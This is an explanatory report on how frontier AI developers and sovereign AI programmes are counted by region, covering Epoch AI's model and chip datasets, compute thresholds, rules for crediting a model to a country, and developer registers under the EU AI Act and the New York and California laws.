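# Frontier AI developers and sovereign AI programmes by region, and the gaps in counting them

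## What a complete count would need

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, at or near the highest current capability. Sovereign AI programmes are government-backed projects to build domestic computing power, models or data for a stated national interest. Both need computing power to train and run AI models, and most of the world's supply is in very few places. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research institute Epoch AI, places the United States and China far ahead of every other country.

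Nobody has published a complete list of frontier AI developers or sovereign AI programmes. Researchers and governments have produced partial counts of models, chips, data centres, legal filings and announced state projects. These counts disagree, partly because their makers had different purposes and partly because they used different criteria for what to include.

### Why anyone counts

Export controls create the most immediate need for a complete count. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials looking for diverted chips need to know where the rest are. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the chip export rules, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centres without such a baseline to looking for a needle in a haystack. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working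 paper from a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling has likely reached a scale that significantly undermines the controls, and proposed adding a notification requirement for AI chips to the export regulations. Meeting licensing requirements also takes an estimate of the whole supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US policy on the H200, an advanced chip from the American designer Nvidia, requires a showing that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers.

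Regulators count models because some rules apply only to those trained with more than a set amount of compute, so their workload depends on how many models exceed that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 in April 2025. An office that hires enough staff for only the low end of that range could face three times the work it planned for.

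Kumar and Manning's forecast relies on a database that Epoch AI maintains. They fitted their trends to its entries for 2017 to 2023 and left out those for 2024 because new models are added some months late. An undercount doesn't distort the growth rate if the missing share stays constant. If half of all models are absent every year, for example, the growth rate is still correct, but if the missing share changes, it will be wrong. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also used Epoch AI data to chart AI computing clusters by country. They described the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and left China off their chart of planned clusters through 2030 because they had too little information about Chinese plans.

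International safety agreements would need the most complete count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and establish that no undeclared uses exist. That means accounting for all the work of the known data centres and ruling out both hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips. A treaty can fail because the count missed a single developer or programme, whereas a forecast can still be useful if a tenth of them are missing.

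### From a list of names to a census

A list of well-known developers is a poor basis for a complete count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents compute estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI describes only as five of the world's top developers. None of the five is Chinese. The estimates are useful for comparing these developers, but they don't show how many others exist, or whether a Chinese developer uses more compute than the smallest of the five.

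The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025), the international standard for national statistical offices, lists five key features of a population census: individual enumeration, universality within a defined territory, simultaneity, defined periodicity, and the capacity to produce statistics for small areas. All five also apply to a count of AI developers and programmes, though some need adapting.

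Individual enumeration means recording each unit and its characteristics separately. The standard allows census takers to use administrative registers as well as interviews, so an AI census could rely largely on company filings. Separate records make cross-classification possible, for example to identify developers that both train above a given scale and rent their chips abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It names the largest American buyers but groups all companies based in China into one category, so readers can't tell how many companies own the chips in that category.

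Universality means counting every unit within the scope exactly once. A national census can use a border to fix its scope, but an AI census needs a written rule, such as "every organisation that trained a model of at least this size". Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. A survey that asked every cloud company for its capacity could therefore count the same chips twice.

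A common reference date matters more for chips than for people because the stock of chips changes so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate that is nearly 60% in six months, so two equal buyers could look very unequal if one figure dates from spring and the other from autumn. The count also has to specify which event it dates. Chip designers book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the machines can take weeks or months more to come online.

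The count would have to be repeated regularly, under the same rules each time, to track changes. The United Nations recommends a national census at least every ten years. If the recent pace held, new AI computing capacity would double about thirteen times in that period, so a useful interval for AI is closer to a quarter or a year.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, came close to a true census by keeping the population small. They counted the cloud regions of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres that a cloud company offers to customers under one place name. As of October 2023, they found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most widely used for AI. ITPro's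 *So much for data sovereignty* reported a later count of 225 regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Some of the increase is probably growth, but some may come from a wider definition of the relevant hardware, because the 2023 census looked for five Nvidia models and left out custom chips such as Google's.

The remaining feature is statistics for small areas and small groups. Similarly, a count of AI developers should list a country with a single developer under its own name rather than include it in "rest of world".

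A census is a count meant to include every member of a defined population at a stated date. Coverage is the share of the true population, or of its total computing power, that a dataset contains. These two shares can differ widely. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training compute recorded for 2023. A dataset restricted to those models would have high coverage by compute but could still omit most models.

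### Choosing the unit

Companies are the easiest unit to look up because they have registered names and many publish accounts, but they are a poor guide to who builds models. Google's chips serve the Google DeepMind laboratory, Google's other products and outside cloud customers, and the company does not publish how their use is divided. Mergers also affect the count. When SpaceX acquired xAI, an independent developer became a laboratory inside a larger company, which reduced the number of specialist AI companies by one but left the number of laboratories unchanged.

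Counting laboratories avoids that problem but requires information that parent companies seldom release. Models are easier to find publicly, through papers, product launches and download pages. But the number of models is a poor guide to the number of developers, because one laboratory may release ten in a year and another only one, and a model kept for internal use may have no public record.

Data centres are hard to hide, but they are also hard to assign to a developer, because one building can serve many tenants and one developer can use many buildings. The choice of physical unit can also reverse a ranking. In the October 2023 census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 27 GPU-equipped cloud regions in China and 22 in the United States. When they counted only regions with the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful training chip, they found eight in the United States and none in China. Neither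 count includes the number of chips in each region, which cloud companies treat as highly confidential. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could supply a figure.

Government projects are the least well-defined unit to count. An announcement may describe a finished supercomputer or a plan without a site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. It counts each project as one entry, even where the project set up several facilities, so half of the projects is not necessarily half of the facilities or computing capacity. The paper also weights each project by its investment value.

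### FLOP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. Even specialists mix these up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes training thresholds as a number of operations per second, although figures such as 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> in this context are totals.

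An H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses an AI chip's rated speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

A short calculation links the two units. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, citing an Epoch AI estimate, equates 4 million H100e with 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for each H100. Ten thousand H100s therefore perform about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second at rated speed, and a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take them a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs do not reach the rated speed, and at 40% of it the run would take about 29 days.

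The H100e unit is based on rated compute, so equal numbers of H100e need not be equally useful. Memory and the links between chips also limit performance, especially when a model is running for users rather than being trained. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Where the frontier begins

Most rules for deciding who counts as a frontier developer use training compute. It is a single number that a developer can know in advance and outsiders can sometimes estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it as a stand-in, on the ground that AI safety is too poorly understood to support a discussion of better rules.

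A compute threshold can be fixed or can move with the field. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that two publicly available models were above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in April 2025, and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. They also tested a moving threshold, which counts any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. With it, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. The moving threshold suits a count of leaders better, since a fixed one eventually includes models that aren't among the leaders. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which the developer may keep secret.

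Compute is also an input, and developers differ in how much capability they get from it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms can all raise capability without more FLOP. A compute rule could therefore exclude an efficient developer whose models match those of a richer rival. That risk is greatest where export controls make chips scarce and give engineers a strong reason to use compute efficiently.

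To count models by measured capability, testers run every model on the same tasks and include those that score above a chosen threshold. This works only for models that testers can access, and results can change with the test conditions. A test also stops distinguishing the leading models once they all score near the maximum.

A third approach converts scores into time. Suppose the world's best model first scores 70 on a test in January, and a rival's model first does so in August. The rival is seven months behind, so it would be included in a count with a twelve-month limit but not in one with a six-month limit. Months are easier to grasp than test points, but the lag depends on release dates, so a developer that holds back a finished model for safety checks looks further behind than it is. A seven-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when the leaders are progressing faster.

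### Which country gets the credit

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, has its head office in country A. It trains its models on 20,000 chips in a data centre in country B, which it rents from a cloud company based in country D. Investors in country C own most of its shares. Five reasonable rules for assigning Tarn's activity to a country give four different answers.

| Rule | Country credited |
|---|---|
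| Models, by the developer's head office | A |
| Used compute: chips, by who runs work on them | A |
| Hosted compute: chips, by where they stand | B |
| Developers, by who owns the company | C |
| Owned compute: chips, by who bought them | D |

Existing counts use different rows of this table. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which covers models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, goes by the location of the authors' primary organisation, so Tarn's models would count for A. *AI Chip Owners* would credit the 20,000 chips to the cloud company in D, and Tarn would not appear in it. OpenAI and Anthropic also own only a small part of the compute they use, so most of it is credited to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate dataset of the compute developers use, whoever owns it.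 For hosted compute, Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Tarn's arrangement is an example of offshore compute, meaning that a company rents chips located in another country and uses them remotely. Counts can easily miss it. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling, for instance, covers hardware physically moved into China but not the foreign cloud compute that Chinese customers use, which US rules generally permit.

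A state can claim legal authority over a data centre because it is on the state's territory or because the company operating it is one of the state's nationals. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated 18% of the 775 non-US projects in their dataset, but 48% by investment value. They could not identify the operator of projects worth another 36%, so the American share by value within the dataset could be between 48% and 84%. A government can therefore fund a data centre on its own territory and call it sovereign while a foreign state still has legal authority over the operator.

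### Five tests for a partial count

Since no full census exists, the practical question is how far to trust each partial count. Five tests help.

1. A defined unit. The compilers state whether one entry is a company, a laboratory, a model, a data centre or a government project, and how they treat mergers, joint ventures and projects with several sites.

2. A stated entry rule. Somebody else could apply the rule to a new case and reach the same decision. "More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP" passes if the compilers also explain how they estimate FLOP. "Leading developers" does not.

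3. A stated region rule. Each entry has a country, and the compilers specify whether that is the country of the head office, the hardware, the user or the owner.

4. Graded evidence. A company filing, a press report and an analyst's inference deserve different levels of trust, and the dataset should mark which is which. Epoch AI goes some way towards this for chip sales. It gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, most of them spanning a factor of about two, and ranks its Nvidia figures as the most reliable and its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least.

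5. A measured undercount. The compilers compare their total with an independent one and publish the difference. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does so: its authors checked their dataset against chip production and sales and estimated that it captures 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity. The Federal Reserve's label for its Chinese figures, "lower-bound estimates", is honest but gives no idea of the size of the gap. Ideally the compilers would measure the undercount separately for each country, because a single worldwide figure leaves open whether the missing chips are in China, in the United States or somewhere else.

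## Counting developers by the models they release

One way to count developers is to take a list of published models and identify the organisations behind them. The largest public list is Epoch AI's model database, which covers machine-learning systems from 1950 onwards. Epoch AI advertises it as holding more than 3,200 systems, but its public page, *AI Models*, gives over 3,500, and *Records*, a guide to its data fields, gives 3,731. The database keeps growing, so the highest figure is probably the newest.

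The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes its country counts from this database. The institute warns that the data are selected manually and are not a census of all AI models.

### What gets a model onto the list

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for entering the database. There must be reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must have a component that learns, and somebody must actually have trained it. Epoch AI then marks a model as "notable" if it meets any one of these criteria:

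- more than 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

About 30% of the database (1,128 models) qualifies. Most of these criteria are specific enough for an outsider to apply, but the last is not. The citation rule has also changed. The 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required 1,000 citations, and the public page still lists that number.

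A developer can release a notable model without being at the frontier. A university group's model can qualify by setting a record on a specialised benchmark. The University of Illinois had three notable models in 2025, as many as Meta.

The second main list uses a simpler rule and covers "large-scale" models, meaning those trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI has flagged 521 models that meet or may meet this threshold, so a missing compute figure does not automatically exclude a model. The list includes many models that the notability criteria leave out. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) identified at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.

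The threshold is now far below the frontier. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 5,000 times the threshold. A separate "frontier" label covers the models that used the most compute when they were released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) applies this label to the top ten, but the guide to the data fields applies it to the top five.

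A large-scale model also doesn't always come from a large-scale developer. Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes the compute used to train any pretrained base model in a model's total, so a company that adapts somebody else's large model can pass the threshold with little training of its own. Epoch AI records the base model for 709 entries, so a user could separate many adapted models from those trained from scratch.

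### Which country gets a joint model

The AI Index credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there, so one model can count once for each of several countries. Our World in Data also allows this. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the same database but divides each joint model equally between its countries.

Suppose developers release ten models in a year, of which six are American, two are Chinese and two are joint projects between the two countries. Under the AI Index's rule, the United States gets eight credits and China gets four, a total of twelve credits for ten models. Under Poleg's rule, the United States gets seven and China gets three.

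Double counting is common enough to affect the totals. Stanford HAI's regional figures for all models released by the end of 2025 add up to 3,685. Epoch AI's whole database held only 3,545 models in June 2026, so the regional figures probably include at least 140 repeats.

Google DeepMind is a harder case because the laboratory spans two countries. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* assigns its Gemini 3 Flash to both the United Kingdom and the United States. In the AI Index, DeepMind's work counts towards Google's total of 12 notable models in 2025, but the United Kingdom has only one. If the compilers had credited every DeepMind model to both countries, the British figure would probably be several times higher. Epoch AI also has a "Multinational" label for organisations associated with several countries, and a model with only this label adds nothing to any country's count.

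### The latest counts

The AI Index counts 95 notable models for 2025, using a copy of the database from 12 February 2026. The United States has 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. The count of all recorded models is cumulative and includes small and obscure ones.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | All recorded models to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1,618 |
| China | 30 | 849 |
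| United Kingdom | 1 | 229 |
| France | 1 | 141 |
| Canada | 1 | 125 |

These figures are least reliable for the most recent year. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but according to the AI Index, releases fell in every major region in 2025. The likely explanation is that the 15 comes from the previous year's AI Index and that Epoch AI has since added many older models. If China's count fell to 30, its revised figure for 2024 must be at least 31, more than double the original.

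The American figure for 2024 must also have risen, from somewhat below 50 to above it, but probably by a smaller proportion than China's. The first published count for 2024 therefore missed a larger share of China's notable models than of America's. If the same happens with the 2025 figures, the 50 to 30 comparison overstates the American lead. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, so the late additions are mostly lesser-known models.

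Chinese models have also historically been less likely to meet the notability criteria, so Epoch AI used its full database when it studied Chinese compute trends in early 2025.

Outside the two leaders, the gaps depend on how well developers document their models. The wider count includes 330 models for East Asia and the Pacific excluding China, 74 for the Middle East and North Africa, 21 for South Asia and 2 for Latin America and the Caribbean. It includes none for sub-Saharan Africa, although researchers have published several language models for the region, including AfriBERTa and EthioLLM. Stanford HAI therefore considers the figures conservative for regions with less systematic reporting.

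The August 2026 update of Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) lists 20 countries and territories with at least one model trained using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, including Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine but not India. India's absence could mean that no Indian developer has trained a model at that scale, or that Epoch AI hasn't found the evidence. Epoch AI searched non-English media and leaderboards for this list, but concentrated on Chinese sources.

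### Estimating compute that nobody has disclosed

Of the 3,731 models, which date from 1950 onward, 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. Epoch AI reported in May 2025 that 44 (63%) of the 70 notable base models released in 2023 had one. The share for all models released that year is probably lower, because notable models attract more research.

Developers report few of these figures directly. When a developer publishes some details of its training run, Epoch AI can usually calculate the rest in one of two ways. It used both in its entry for Llama 2-70B, a language model Meta released in 2023.

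The first estimate is based on the hardware. Meta reported using Nvidia A100 chips for a total of 1.72 million hours, and each chip has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying the hours by the peak speed, and assuming the chips ran at 40% of that peak, gives 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The second method counts arithmetic operations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, or piece of text. Training also requires a backward pass to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per parameter per token. For 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, within 10% of the hardware estimate.

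Neither calculation works if the developer keeps the chips, training time, parameters and data secret. Epoch AI can then estimate the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Using models with known compute, its researchers fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then read off how much compute would normally produce the model's scores. They can combine this estimate with any evidence about the chips available to the developer.

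This method assumes that the undisclosed model converts compute into capability about as efficiently as the known models do. If its developer has found a better training method, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI reduces the error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but this requires judging the efficiency of a model it knows little about. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

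Epoch AI grades each record by its least certain entry for compute, parameters or training data. It expects a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for records marked "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have a range of about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is too wide to show whether the model is above the EU AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

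### The largest models disclose the least

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI attributes partly to missing data. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

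The missing information makes the compute rankings less useful. Grok 4, released in 2025, still has the largest known training run, but later models are more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI lists new records in 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. These models may have used less compute than Grok 4, or they may have used more but there is too little evidence to estimate it.

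Even a correct figure for one model is a poor guide to a developer's total compute. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

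Comparisons between countries have the same problem. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that recent data cannot fully support the comparison because US developers haven't reported their figures. In Poleg's chart, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. The chart includes only models with a numerical estimate, so a very large model without one adds nothing to its country's share.

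### Counting the companies directly

Epoch AI also keeps a dataset on the companies themselves, *AI Companies*, launched in September 2025. It covers revenue, funding, staff, usage and spending on compute. Epoch AI says it has no formal selection criteria. It prioritised companies whose models are near the frontier or that are among the most commercially significant, and it left out some important ones, such as Alibaba, because too little information is available.

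The omission of Alibaba is serious because its 11 notable models in 2025 put it third in the world, behind OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12. A dataset that requires good financial information favours companies that publish accounts or attract a lot of press coverage, and tends to miss large but opaque ones.

This dataset holds 11 companies, 7 of them with a valuation, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Epoch AI grades its evidence here too, which is useful because press reports can change quickly. In autumn 2026 it replaced reports that put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion with a figure of $50 billion, after the *Financial Times* reported that the higher number came from an investor analysis that included revenue kept by OpenAI's cloud partners.

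The dataset has only 11 entries and no rule for choosing them, so it cannot show how many frontier developers exist. It is better suited to comparing the finances of companies a reader has already decided to study.

### Independent developers outside China

The table below covers developers outside China that are not part of a hyperscaler (a company with one of the largest data-centre fleets). It includes SpaceXAI on that basis, although SpaceX owns it. The models are dated examples, not necessarily each developer's newest. The last two columns show how many models the developer has in the AI Index's chart of notable models by organisation, and whether it is one of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use.

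| Developer | Base | Example model | Notable models, 2025 | In *AI Chip Users* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro (2026) | 19 | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 7 | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | United States | Grok 4 (2025) | 5, as xAI | Yes |
| Allen Institute for AI | United States | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | 1 | No |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large (2024) | Not on the chart | No |
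| Cohere | Canada | Command A (2025) | Not on the chart | No |
| Sakana AI | Japan | EvoLLM-JP (2024) | Not on the chart | No |

A developer missing from the chart may still have released a notable model. The chart shows only 20 organisations. The last five have one model each and are in alphabetical order, ending with Hong Kong Polytechnic University, so an organisation with one model and a name later in the alphabet may have been cut off. France and Canada each have one notable model for 2025, but no French or Canadian organisation is on the chart. Mistral may be the missing French developer, although France's credit could instead come from a French co-author of a model built elsewhere.

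The number of models a developer releases is also a poor measure of its standing. OpenAI released almost three times as many notable models as Anthropic in 2025, but their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, has the same total as the Chinese search company Baidu.

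### Developers and models that never appear

Epoch AI can include models that developers have announced but not released, using its "unreleased" category, but not models that nobody outside the company knows about. Its researchers think the largest models at any given time are probably publicly known, but they can't test that assumption with a database of public models.

Secret models distort a count of developers less than a count of models, because one documented model is enough to identify a developer. If OpenAI kept its best system for internal use, the database would understate OpenAI's capability and compute, but would still list the company because of its earlier releases.

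The model database omits any company that has not released or announced a trained model. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI each raised at least $1 billion before releasing a frontier model of their own. Such a company could rent thousands of chips and employ researchers from leading laboratories without appearing in the database, perhaps for years after it became relevant to a regulator or treaty inspector.

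Funding data could identify these companies sooner. The *AI Companies* dataset already has fields for funding rounds, valuations and staff, none of which requires a released model. A rule such as "every company that has raised at least $1 billion to train general-purpose models" would cover all three start-ups. But it would also include companies that later spend the money on something else, and miss laboratories that a parent company or government funds internally, since they have no funding rounds to report.

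## Legal registers of AI developers

Some laws require AI developers to identify themselves to a government, usually once a model's training compute passes a threshold. Such a register could fill some gaps in a database of published models, because a regulator can demand figures that outsiders can only estimate and can penalise false answers. However, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China did not design these systems to count every developer, and each system leaves some out.

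### The EU's duty to notify

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission can amend the criteria as technology changes.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official page on the procedure, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before it finishes training. In the same filing, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, including models below the threshold.

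Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). A Chinese developer selling access to a model in France therefore has the same duty as Mistral. A provider can also be a public authority, so the Act can apply to a government that develops a model and places it on the market itself.

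Notifications go to the Commission, but the Act also requires it to publish and regularly update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published this list yet.

When it does, the list may be long. A year after Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold is already only a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so the list would include many developers well behind the leaders.

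Designation could add a highly capable model that would otherwise be left out because it took less compute to train. But the Commission put off work on the designation criteria in 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Some large models fall outside the system. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory could therefore keep its most capable research model off the list. Models on the market before August 2025 also have a transitional period, so the first version of the list could omit older ones.

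### What the Commission's first requests reveal

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

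According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. It said the 30-odd companies were answering questions about safety, which conflicts with Mondaq's more detailed account. The Commission has not named any of the companies.

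These requests give a rough minimum for the number of providers the Commission knows about. Another 22 companies have signed all or part of its voluntary code of practice. If none of these 22 had stayed out of the talks, the Commission knew of more than 50 providers. Most of them probably don't build frontier models, because the duty to publish a training summary has no compute threshold.

Independent researchers have used the same duty to look for gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not need a second summary if Luna is the base model for Sol. The Commission's list could also change depending on whether two versions count as one model, although a count of developers would not.

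### Who signed the code of practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the only list of developers that the Commission has clearly published. The code sets out ways to comply with the Act in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026 it had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

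Meta had not signed, and neither had Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other large Chinese developer. OpenAI and Google, which along with Alibaba were the three organisations with the most notable models in 2025, had signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, so its absence from the list doesn't show whether it has a model above the threshold.

The list also includes companies that few people would call frontier developers, such as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, and ServiceNow, which sells business software. The Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, but it doesn't say which signatories those are.

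Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the Commission first announced them, so at least four of those are no longer listed. The Commission doesn't say on its page whether those companies withdrew, merged or stopped providing models.

A voluntary list may also be skewed towards smaller companies. Before enforcement began, an official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). The largest American developers signed the code, but signing commits them to a method of compliance without revealing how much compute they use.

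### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set a training-compute threshold ten times the EU's. A "frontier model" is trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a company that develops one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* confirms that the two states use the same thresholds.

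Under the relevant section of the Act, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the compute test counts the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies afterwards. For example, if a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the original run and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the model meets the test.

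If a second company downloads this model and adapts it with another 10<sup>24</sup> operations, Epoch AI would count the base model's compute too. Under New York's definition, however, a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The second company has used only 1% of that amount, so it would probably not qualify. On this point, the legal rule is a better guide to who can train a frontier model from scratch.

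Few developers clearly meet both the compute and revenue tests. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. SpaceXAI should also qualify, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about five times the threshold compute, and the revenue test counts affiliates such as SpaceX. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test. If they register, they will confirm that they have trained, or started training, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That would give researchers a minimum compute figure for companies that publish none.

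California has no equivalent register. Large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks on their own websites, and all frontier developers publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Anyone wanting a list has to search for these documents company by company. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York requires identical frameworks and reports, so researchers can check New York's list against the Californian documents and investigate any company that has published a framework but is missing from the list.

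The documents are less useful for checking compute. New York's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but doesn't have to give its training compute. Developers can include the required information in the technical documents they already publish, but they publish these for smaller models too, so a report doesn't prove that a model is above the threshold.

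New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 with a new state office called DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what they have to declare:

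- every name under which the company does business
- its principal place of business and any offices in New York
- its main owners
- three contacts for government inquiries

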